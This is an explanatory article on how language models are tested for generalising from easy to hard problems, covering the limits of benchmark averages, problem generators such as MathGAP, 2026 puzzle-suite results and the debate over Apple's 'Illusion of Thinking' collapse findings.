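# Testing whether language models generalise from easy to hard problems, and finding the conditions under which they fail

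## What does a benchmark score leave unexplained?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies mainly use benchmarks to compare language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It answers a question by predicting one token after another. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

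A benchmark score is the share of problems that a model got right. It does not show how the model reached its answers or where it would start to fail. In particular, success on easy problems does not show whether the model can also solve harder ones of the same kind, an ability researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. They study these questions with other tests, most of which are made by changing an ordinary problem.

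To score a model on a benchmark, an evaluator compares its final answer to each problem with a stored one, then divides the number of matches by the number of problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies usually report the result as an exact-match average or as pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt per problem. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, so a model that answers 12,000 correctly scores 85.5%. Leaderboards publicly rank models by such averages. When the best models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them and researchers call it saturated. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is saturated because current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025).

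### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. Model A solves every question up to level 8 and none above it. Model B solves eight of the ten questions at every level. Both score 80% and tie on the leaderboard.

A user would find A and B very different. A is always right on level 3 questions, while B is wrong one time in five. On level 10 questions, A always fails and B usually succeeds. If B's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the user can raise its accuracy from 80% to 89.6% by asking three times and taking the majority answer, but doing the same with A at level 9 gains nothing.

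The tie also depends on how the test's designer mixed the levels, and a different mix could put either model ahead. Without levels 9 and 10, A scores 100% and B scores 80%. If half the questions come from those two levels, A drops to 50% and B stays at 80%.

Plotting accuracy against difficulty gives an accuracy curve, which removes this ambiguity. A's curve stays near the top and then drops sharply, while B's is flat. Judging by these curves, at level 11, which nobody has tested, A will presumably fail and B will presumably score about 80%. Whether the forecast for B is reliable depends on how B gets its answers.

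Models with the same accuracy can differ in how they work, and the difference can be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether transcripts could predict each model's ability on harder problems. It used only transcripts of problems the models had solved, so accuracy could not inform the predictions. The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. Across 16 models, it cut the prediction error by a factor of about five compared with a baseline that used only the scores. But the method was not dependable, since in mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten historical periods the researchers tried.

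### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "Mia buys 3 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?" A model correctly answers 31. There are at least four possible explanations for how it reached that answer.

The model may have seen the problem in training and recalled the answer, which is memorisation. It may have seen thousands of problems that call for multiplying and then subtracting, and applied the same steps because this one looks similar, which is pattern matching. It may have used a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the problem is multiple-choice and 31 is the only odd number among the options, a model that has learned to pick the option that differs from the rest can answer without doing any arithmetic. Or the model may have followed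 a procedure that works in general, keeping track of what Mia has after each event.

The answer 31 fits all of these explanations, but an evaluator can distinguish them by changing the problem. She can lengthen it into a chain of forty purchases and gifts. She can reword it but keep the numbers, so that Omar has crayons in boxes of a dozen. Or she can have Mia give away 1 pack instead of 5 pencils, which makes the right answer 24. A model that recalls the original answer will still give 31, and one that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will give 35.

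| Explanation | Problem enlarged | Problem reworded | Problem altered so that the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Fails, unless the larger version was in the training data too | Fails once the wording is far enough from the original | Gives the old answer |
| Pattern matching | Succeeds while the familiar recipe fits, then fails | Mostly succeeds, but may fail if the new wording hides the resemblance | Applies the old recipe to the new problem |
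| Shortcut | Depends on whether the cue is still there | Succeeds if the cue lies outside the wording | Succeeds only where the cue still happens to point to the right answer |
| General procedure | Succeeds, apart from slips that add up over many steps | Succeeds | Succeeds |

No single change to a problem can show whether a model recalled the answer or worked it out. Success on a reworded problem rules out little more than word-for-word recall. A model may also fail on a larger problem despite using a general procedure, because errors accumulate. If it performs each step correctly 99% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without an error in 82% of cases, but 100 steps in only 37%. Each answer also needs its own explanation, since the same model may recall one answer and work out the next.

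A system can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this performance without competence. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner, because it had been reading the questioner's face. Mitchell also describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when the experimenters withheld the diagrams, because the words of the questions correlated with the right answers. Her everyday example is a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution but cannot do a slightly different version.

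### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues sort correct answers into three classes. Memorisation means retrieving a token sequence that the model has seen before, nearly token for token, and it works only if the surface of the question has changed little. Their example is an MMLU item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the answer, "appeal to ignorance", cannot derive it.

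Comprehension, in their sense, is the use of learned associations between tokens. It still works after paraphrase and minor changes, but involves no step-by-step search. In one of their examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the close association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to identify the right option. This sense of comprehension is much weaker than the everyday one, and it covers most of what the table above calls pattern matching, along with many shortcuts.

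Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. Formally, the system starts from an input *x* and computes a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on. It stops at the first step *k* where a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) equals 1, meaning that it has reached the goal. The system must choose each step based on the state so far, and the number of steps must depend on the input, so a procedure that always takes five steps does not count as reasoning.

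Reasoning traces matter to the argument because a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length in a single pass. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs. The traces are therefore directly relevant to enlarged problems, which require more steps.

The three classes describe ways of answering, not kinds of question. Nwadike and colleagues write that memorisation or association alone cannot answer a certain logic question from a dataset called LogiQA, but that is true only of a model that has not seen the question. Their discussion of contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in the training data, shows why. A model that has seen three grade-school word problems may have to reason through the fourth. One that has seen 10,000 may complete the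 next by something like muscle memory, and one that has seen the test question need only recall it. The final answer is the same in each case, so they want evaluators to grade the reasoning trace as well.

One objection is that if a model gives right answers however a problem is enlarged, reworded or altered, a user loses nothing by not knowing whether to call it reasoning. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) comes close to this view on one kind of error. Some models still advise walking to a nearby carwash to get one's car cleaned, but the article suggests that such slips may matter little in practice, because a system doing a larger task would probably catch its own mistake. Recent results in mathematics also support the objection. By July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, one of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, and it could not have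 memorised the solution because the problem was still unsolved.

The objection is right about the word, but it assumes robustness, which still has to be shown. An evaluator can test only finitely many variants of a problem, and calling a model robust is a claim about the variants she has not tested. The rival explanations imply different results on those variants. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell makes a similar practical point, that whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning affects what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it. Even Epoch AI sees a use for reasoning tests, because AI systems fail at long practical tasks and researchers need to find out why.

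### What Hardt defends in benchmarks

The field relies on benchmark scores even though they explain so little. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who has written a book on benchmarking, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Hardt at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". A benchmark splits data into a training set, which model builders can use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank the models. Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' objections, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. According to statistical theory,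 the test set should have been kept hidden. Researchers instead put it on the internet and competed on it for years, which should have ruined it but did not.

He defends the ranking of models. Models that did better on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind the advances of the 2010s, also tended to do better on other datasets. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over to new data as the ranking does. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford notes that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same.

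Hardt argues that language models have weakened even this defence. They train on huge collections of web text, so evaluators do not know how much each one has trained on material relevant to a given test, and a worse model may score higher because it has seen more of that material. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order at the top, a problem familiar from voting theory. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, it also becomes hard to say who should mark the answers. Using other models as judges does not solve this, because they score their own output too highly.

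Giving every model the same training before a test can partly correct for unequal preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. They then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it, and the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. The study covered only small models, with no more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The new ranking also measures what a model could do after preparation, so the old one may matter more to someone who uses a model as it comes.

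Even a stable ranking also does not show the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. Nor does it make a finite set of questions a measure of general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) had already criticised benchmarks for being treated as such a measure. Hardt does not claim that a ranking does either of these things.

### Why it matters for release decisions

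Developers and governments use capability tests to decide which AI systems need stronger safeguards, in areas such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Benchmarks also play a growing part in regulation, as Eriksson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies of their shortcomings. Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. A research team needs a compass, which shows whether the new model is better than the last, while a regulator needs a certificate, which shows that a system is good enough or safe enough to allow. Ranking the models doesn't help the regulator, who needs to know what level of ability or safety a given score represents. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first, but a regulator often has to decide on the evidence it has, and a mistake harms people who had no part in the measurement.

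Models A and B both score 80%, but if level 10 stands for a dangerous task, A cannot do it and B succeeds four times in five. Failures need explaining as much as successes do. A model's failure on a dangerous task is reassuring if the model has no workable procedure, but not if the phrasing threw it off, because the next user may phrase the request differently.

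## How does accuracy change as problems are made harder in controlled steps?

Models usually become less accurate as problems get larger. Where the decline starts and how steep it looks depend on which aspect of the problem grows, how much text the model may write, and how the evaluator scores the answer. Measuring the decline requires many problems that differ in size and little else. Exams and websites rarely supply these, so researchers write programs, called problem generators, to produce them.

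### How a problem generator works

Tower of Hanoi is a simple case. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for any number of disks, so that number can serve as the size parameter, which the generator raises to make larger instances. A template turns the number into a prompt for the model. More than one list of moves can be correct, so the evaluator also needs a checker, a program that replays the model's moves, rejects the list at the first illegal move and tests whether the disks end up on the right peg.

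Other problems have a single right answer, which a solver can compute. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) generates counting problems, such as the number of ways to pick five books out of seven and line them up with the two maths books side by side. It first samples a formal description consisting of a set of things, operations on them (choose, arrange, divide into groups) and constraints. Sentence templates then translate the description into English for the model, while a counting program works out the exact answer from the same description. The researchers discard any problem that the program cannot solve reliably.

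A generator can produce new instances of a problem after a model's training has ended, so those instances are unlikely to be in the training data. The training data may well include other problems of the same type, though. For example, many textbooks cover Tower of Hanoi and the standard method for solving it.

### What can grow

Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi changes several things at once. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the disks have 3ⁿ legal arrangements. Going from seven disks to ten raises the number of moves from 127 to 1,023 and the number of arrangements from 2,187 to 59,049, and makes the written answer about eight times as long. A model that fails at ten disks may have lost track of where the disks are, made a single mistake in about a thousand moves, or reached its output limit.

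Evaluators can separate these causes only by changing one thing at a time. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the previous result, as in a problem about a long series of purchases and gifts. Width is the number of facts or partial results that the solver must combine, as in adding up a long shopping bill. The search space is the number of possibilities to consider, which can be enormous even if the puzzle takes only a few lines to state. Evaluators can increase text length without changing the other three by adding irrelevant sentences.

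Zhou and colleagues separately varied the number of things to count, the number of constraints and the depth of the operations. Increasing any of them lowered accuracy.

### Building a problem with MathGAP

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, built a generator for arithmetic word problems that works backwards from the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that Tom has 10 stamps. The generator picks a rule that could have produced it: if one person has a certain number and another has so many more, the second person has the sum. The rule calls for two facts, and these become the problem:

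> Nora has 6 stamps. Tom has 4 more stamps than Nora. How many stamps does Tom have?

The solution is a proof tree with the answer at the root and the two given facts as leaves. Its depth, the longest path from root to leaf, is 1, and its width, the number of leaves, is 2.

To deepen the problem, the generator replaces a leaf with a proof of that leaf. Nora's 6 stamps now have to follow from two other facts:

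> Eli has 9 stamps. Nora has 3 fewer stamps than Eli. Tom has 4 more stamps than Nora. How many stamps does Tom have?

The depth is now 2 and the width 3, and each further replacement adds one step and one sentence. Another rule asks for a total, which widens a problem without deepening it. For example, "Nora has 6 stamps, Tom has 10 and Eli has 9. How many do they have together?" has depth 1 however many people are listed.

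Both of these problems are linear, which means that each step uses at most one result the solver had to work out. The generator makes a nonlinear problem by replacing the comparison between Tom and Nora as well:

> Eli has 9 stamps. Nora has 3 fewer stamps than Eli. Sam has 8 stamps. Ivy has 12 stamps. The number of stamps that Tom has more than Nora is the same as the difference between the number that Ivy has and the number that Sam has. How many stamps does Tom have?

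A solver must find Nora's 6, keep it while finding the difference of 4 between Ivy and Sam, and then add the two. The depth is still 2, but the width is 5. Nonlinear problems grow quickly because both branches of the tree split at each level. They have 10 sentences at depth 3 and, by the paper's formula, 170 at depth 7.

Opedal and colleagues wrote 400 problems for each setting and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. On linear problems 6 to 10 steps deep, accuracy tended to decline with depth, although Llama 3 70B stayed close to perfect. Apart from the two GPT models, the models generally did worse on wide problems, which asked for a total over 7 to 11 people, than on deep problems with the same number of sentences. Llama 3 70B's accuracy also declined on the wide problems. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a total takes only one proof step, but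 that step can require up to ten additions when there are eleven numbers.

Nonlinear problems were the hardest. Every model's accuracy fell towards zero as depth rose from 3 to 6. A nonlinear problem of depth 3 has as many sentences as a linear one of depth 9, yet the models usually did considerably worse on it. The wording may explain part of this gap, because nonlinear problems need awkward sentences that equate two differences, and these are probably rare in training data.

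Sentence order also affected accuracy. All five models did worse on linear problems of depth 5 when the researchers moved one sentence to the front, even though this leaves the answer unchanged. They had expected accuracy to fall more the further a sentence moved, but it was lowest when the sentence came from the middle of the problem.

These experiments limited each model to 4,096 tokens, which affected the accuracy of reasoning models more than the problems themselves did. OpenAI's o1 solved 0.25% of nonlinear problems of depth 7 under that limit and 76.5% when it could write 10,000 tokens. The first score alone would have looked like a near-total failure of reasoning. A problem of this depth takes 127 additions and subtractions, so if errors are independent, o1 got about 99.8% of the steps right with the 10,000-token limit.

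The researchers then shuffled the sentences of 100 of these problems and raised the token limit to 25,000. Accuracy was 5% for o1 and 11% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. Shuffling leaves the proof tree unchanged, but the solver has to search all 170 sentences for the facts that each step needs.

### Two earlier results

In 2023 the evidence seemed to point to a more basic limit. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem as computation graphs, in which each node is an intermediate value and arrows connect it to the values needed to compute it. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew.

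Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems did not fix this. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. The researchers also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, in case a general method emerged late. One such run cost $50,000 and brought no improvement on larger problems.

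Dziri and colleagues propose that models solve such tasks by matching pieces of the computation graph to pieces seen in training. A model that has often seen 47 × 6 can reuse the result when computing 347 × 6 without having learned to multiply. As evidence, they report that the models' success depended partly on whether the training examples contained the same partial computations.

They also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right by a surface pattern. For a part *Y* of the answer and some part *X* of the question, they calculated

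(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. The result is 1 if *X* settles *Y* completely and 0 if it says nothing about it. The last digit of 347 × 268 depends only on 7 × 8, so the value there is 1, and the models did learn that pattern. A partly correct product is therefore weak evidence that a model carried out the multiplication.

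Dziri and colleagues argued that errors build up exponentially over many steps and that this may limit such models inherently. The later result for o1 weakens the argument, because a model that gets 99.8% of its steps right can usually complete more than a hundred without an error. The result doesn't settle the matching hypothesis, because every step in a MathGAP problem is a familiar addition or subtraction, and o1 did well only when the sentences came in a convenient order.

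A year later, *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested the smallest possible increase in depth. It chained pairs of problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first question asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the second uses that number as the size of Peter's locker. If a model solves a share *S*₁ of the first questions and *S*₂ of the second questions when each is asked alone, it should solve about *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the model's actual score on the pairs minus this product. A model that scores 90% on each set should score 81% on the pairs, so an actual score of 60% would be a gap of −21 points.

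Most models fell short, and cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as those of more expensive models from the same families, even though their GSM8K scores were similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved over 80% of a set of competition problems but under 60% of the pairs of grade-school problems.

Hosseini and colleagues found that memorised test questions did not explain the gap, since most models did about equally well when the numbers in the questions were changed. Some models made mistakes on the first question only because a second one followed it. Others solved the first but got the second wrong, although they could solve the second alone. Placing an unrelated question before the second lowered accuracy on it only slightly, so the models' main difficulty was using the first answer to solve the second question.

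Models from 2026 still have a gap of this kind. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that each model tested solved the separate steps but not the whole problem in 33–48% of problem families, or 24–37% after a review removed grading errors. In one family, a model solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem in all eight, even though the prompt supplied both intermediate answers. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help. The 2024 study used different problems and a different measure, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the gap has narrowed.

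### The puzzle suites of 2026

Several groups have since built larger sets of puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) followed the design of a 2025 study of four puzzles by researchers at Apple, but used nine, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. Their checkers accepted only fully valid solutions. They report that six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, were highly accurate on small instances, but that accuracy fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle.

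In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used 21 grid puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five instances of each puzzle per level. Larger grids and different clue densities make the higher levels harder.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
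| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

All four models wrote more on harder puzzles. GPT-5's output rose from about 4,200 tokens on the trivial level to 19,900 on the hardest, and Kimi K2's rose from 10,600 to 61,300. Their accuracy still fell, and Kimi K2, which wrote the most at every level, was never more accurate than GPT-5.

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in token use. In each problem, the model gets a formal grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and must decide whether the rules can produce a certain string. With the rules "S becomes A B", "A becomes *red*" and "B becomes *car*", the answer is yes for *red car* and no for *car red*. The number of rules, *G*, and the length of the string, *ℓ*, vary independently. Standard methods take time proportional to *G* × *ℓ*³,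 so doubling the number of rules doubles the time, and doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight.

OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight models, scored 70.4% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. All eight fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. As the strings got longer, the OpenAI models wrote more at first, but their output peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then shrank, even though the task required more steps. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose traces can be inspected, the decline came as the models stopped deriving strings from the rules and began to guess from superficial features. The study appeared in a journal in July 2026, but the researchers ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025.

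*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, made by people rather than a generator and taken from a Japanese puzzle site whose users rarely post solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of them with reasoning switched off and 27% at the highest reasoning setting. Tools that let it make moves, check the board and correct mistakes raised its success rate from 20.2% to 56.0% on a subset of 84 puzzles. With these tools, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning went from zero to 30% on a set of 30 puzzles.

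At GPT-5.2's highest setting, 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning anything. The 27% success rate counts these as unsolved; among requests that returned an answer, the rate was about 42%. As with o1 on MathGAP, part of the model's apparent inability to solve the problems comes from a limit on how long it could run.

Waugh also checked whether puzzles with longer solutions are harder. The number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. How far a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%. Repetitive solutions compress well and tend to be easier, perhaps because the model can continue a pattern instead of making a new decision at each move.

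Two papers from September 2026 extend the curves to newer models. *Codoku* (2026) uses puzzles generated from computer programs, in which the solver works out values inside the program. Five frontier models, working as coding agents with tools, solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles. All five did worse on the large puzzles, of which the best model solved 54%. *MechReasoner* (2026) uses a simulator to generate problems about physical mechanisms. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by between 20 and 75 percentage points from the simplest quarter of the complexity scale to the most complex quarter in each of six problem families. Both papers predate the models released in October and November 2026.

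### Why some curves look like cliffs

Utsho and colleagues expected the shape of the curve to show how a model works. On their hypothesis, accuracy should decline gradually if the model follows an algorithm and drop abruptly if it relies on familiar patterns. Their own arithmetic for Tower of Hanoi undermines this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes a puzzle of *n* disks with probability of about *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Take a model that follows the right algorithm and gets 99.9% of its moves right:

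| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This accuracy curve looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, but it is a smooth exponential decline when plotted against the number of moves. The model works in exactly the same way at every size. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a point, including this one.

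GPT-5's drop from 58.1% to 5.7% in Berdoz and colleagues' results should be interpreted with similar care. The spacing between their difficulty levels is unknown, so "human hard" may be much further from "human normal" than "human normal" is from "human easy". An evaluator could check this by testing grids of intermediate difficulty.

The scoring method also affects the shape of the curve. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions levels off at 50%, as in the grammar test, while accuracy on a full list of moves can fall to zero. Rejecting an answer for a single mistake makes the curve steeper, because larger problems have more places to make one. *MechReasoner* scores answers this way and reports that many rejected answers were mostly correct. Tools tend to flatten the curve, because an agent that can check its work has a chance to correct mistakes. This may be one reason the decline on *Codoku* is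 comparatively mild.

### Can token use define difficulty?

If neither the number of moves nor the size of the grid measures difficulty well, one could let the models define it. In November 2026, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, proposed a measure based on how much a model has to write before it gets a problem right. The model writes one long trace of up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers cut the trace off at a series of points from 1,000 tokens upwards and make the model answer from what it has written so far. This gives a curve of accuracy against token budget, and the complexity of the task is the area above that curve:

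*C* = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve) / (log 16,000 − log 1,000).

The token budget runs on a logarithmic scale, so each of the four doublings between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens counts equally. A task that a model always fails below 4,000 tokens and always solves above that has a complexity of about 0.5. The complexity is about 0.75 if the model needs 8,000 tokens, and 1 if it never succeeds.

Wu and colleagues had good reason not to rely on the textbook measure of difficulty, which is how fast the best algorithm's running time grows with input size. Across 12 algorithmic tasks, this measure was nearly unrelated to how much five open models wrote. For lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to sort the list than to find a subset with a given sum, although sorting is easy for a computer and the subset problem is a classic hard one. Sorting requires the model to write out the whole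 list, and it can make a mistake on any number.

This measure risks being circular, however, because 1 − *C* is the model's average accuracy over the budgets tested, apart from the logarithmic weighting. A graph of the model's accuracy against *C* would therefore slope downward by construction, and saying that the model failed because the task has a complexity of 0.9 would not explain the failure. Difficulty estimates based on many models' results have the same weakness when evaluators use them to explain those same results.

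The reasoning is no longer circular if the complexity measured on one model predicts something about another. Wu and colleagues found that their measure ranked the 12 tasks in a similar order across the five models, with an average rank correlation of 0.834, where 1 means identical rankings. But counting the tokens in each trace did as well, at 0.836. Their measure did better on nine tasks about airline fees, basketball contracts and taxes, with a correlation of 0.941 against 0.697 for the token count, and it changed less when they reworded the prompt. It should also be more reliable than a token count on problems like those of Petty and colleagues, where models write less on the hardest strings, so a token count would make those strings look easy.

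They also used the measure to order a small model's training problems from easy to hard. The model then scored 44.4% on the kinds of task it had trained on, compared with 41.8% for random order and 44.2% for ordering by trace length. The 0.2-point advantage over trace length is little evidence that the more elaborate measure captures something length misses.

Models with similar training may share the same weaknesses, so agreement between them does not make the measure a general scale of difficulty. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the measure and the difficulty labels that GPT-4o had assigned to a mathematics dataset. They concluded that human difficulty and model difficulty differ, but the comparison involved no human solvers.

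*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared models with people on 100 puzzles of several types. Token counts were strongly correlated between models (0.76 to 0.88). Within each type, puzzles that took models more tokens also tended to take people more time. Across all types together, puzzles that took models more tokens tended to take people less time (correlations of −0.51 to −0.32). Models used the most tokens on mazes, which people solved faster than average.

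## What does a sudden collapse on large puzzles show?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known report of a collapse, in which accuracy falls to near zero beyond some problem size. They found that reasoning models solved small puzzles reliably and large ones almost never, and suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics blamed the tests, because some answers were too long to write out and some puzzles had no solution. Both faults were real, but the models had already begun to fail on smaller puzzles that had neither.

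### The Apple experiment

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could enlarge step by step and that were less likely than contest mathematics to be in the training data, so they used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty square, and the player swaps the two groups by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a new order, moving one top block at a time.

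| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | About 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to *n* | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to *n* | By 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every list of moves.

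They divided the results into three regimes. On small puzzles the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles both kinds scored zero. This held when the researchers gave both kinds the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. An ordinary model writes shorter answers, so it gets more attempts with the same number of tokens, but the extra attempts did not help on the large puzzles.

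The reasoning traces grew with the puzzles until near the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then became shorter, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a built-in limit on how much reasoning effort these models can use.

They also added a solution algorithm to the prompt, expecting that following a procedure would be much easier than finding one. Accuracy barely changed, and the collapse came at about the same size. On Tower of Hanoi, the models probably knew the textbook algorithm already, so they were failing to carry it out. The researchers got the same result on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it, printed in the appendix to a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, is a trial-and-error search that tries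 every legal move and backs up from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the Checker Jumping test does not separate planning from execution.

### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Lawsen (2025) that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its objections still deserve an answer, since the Apple researchers changed their experiments in response to criticisms it contained.

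One objection was that solutions to the largest puzzles were too long to fit within the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle (about 41,000 tokens) but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle (about 82,000 tokens). Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

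The token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the whole answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, his defence of the Apple study. Lawsen concedes in the comment that the collapse comes well before the limit. An early draft of the comment had put the limit at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse, but only by assuming that a model writes out the full list of moves again after each step. Readers pointed out that models do not do this.

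Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. If this were the usual cause of failure, the moves a model did write would be correct, but in the Apple data they often were not. At eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and at ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023.

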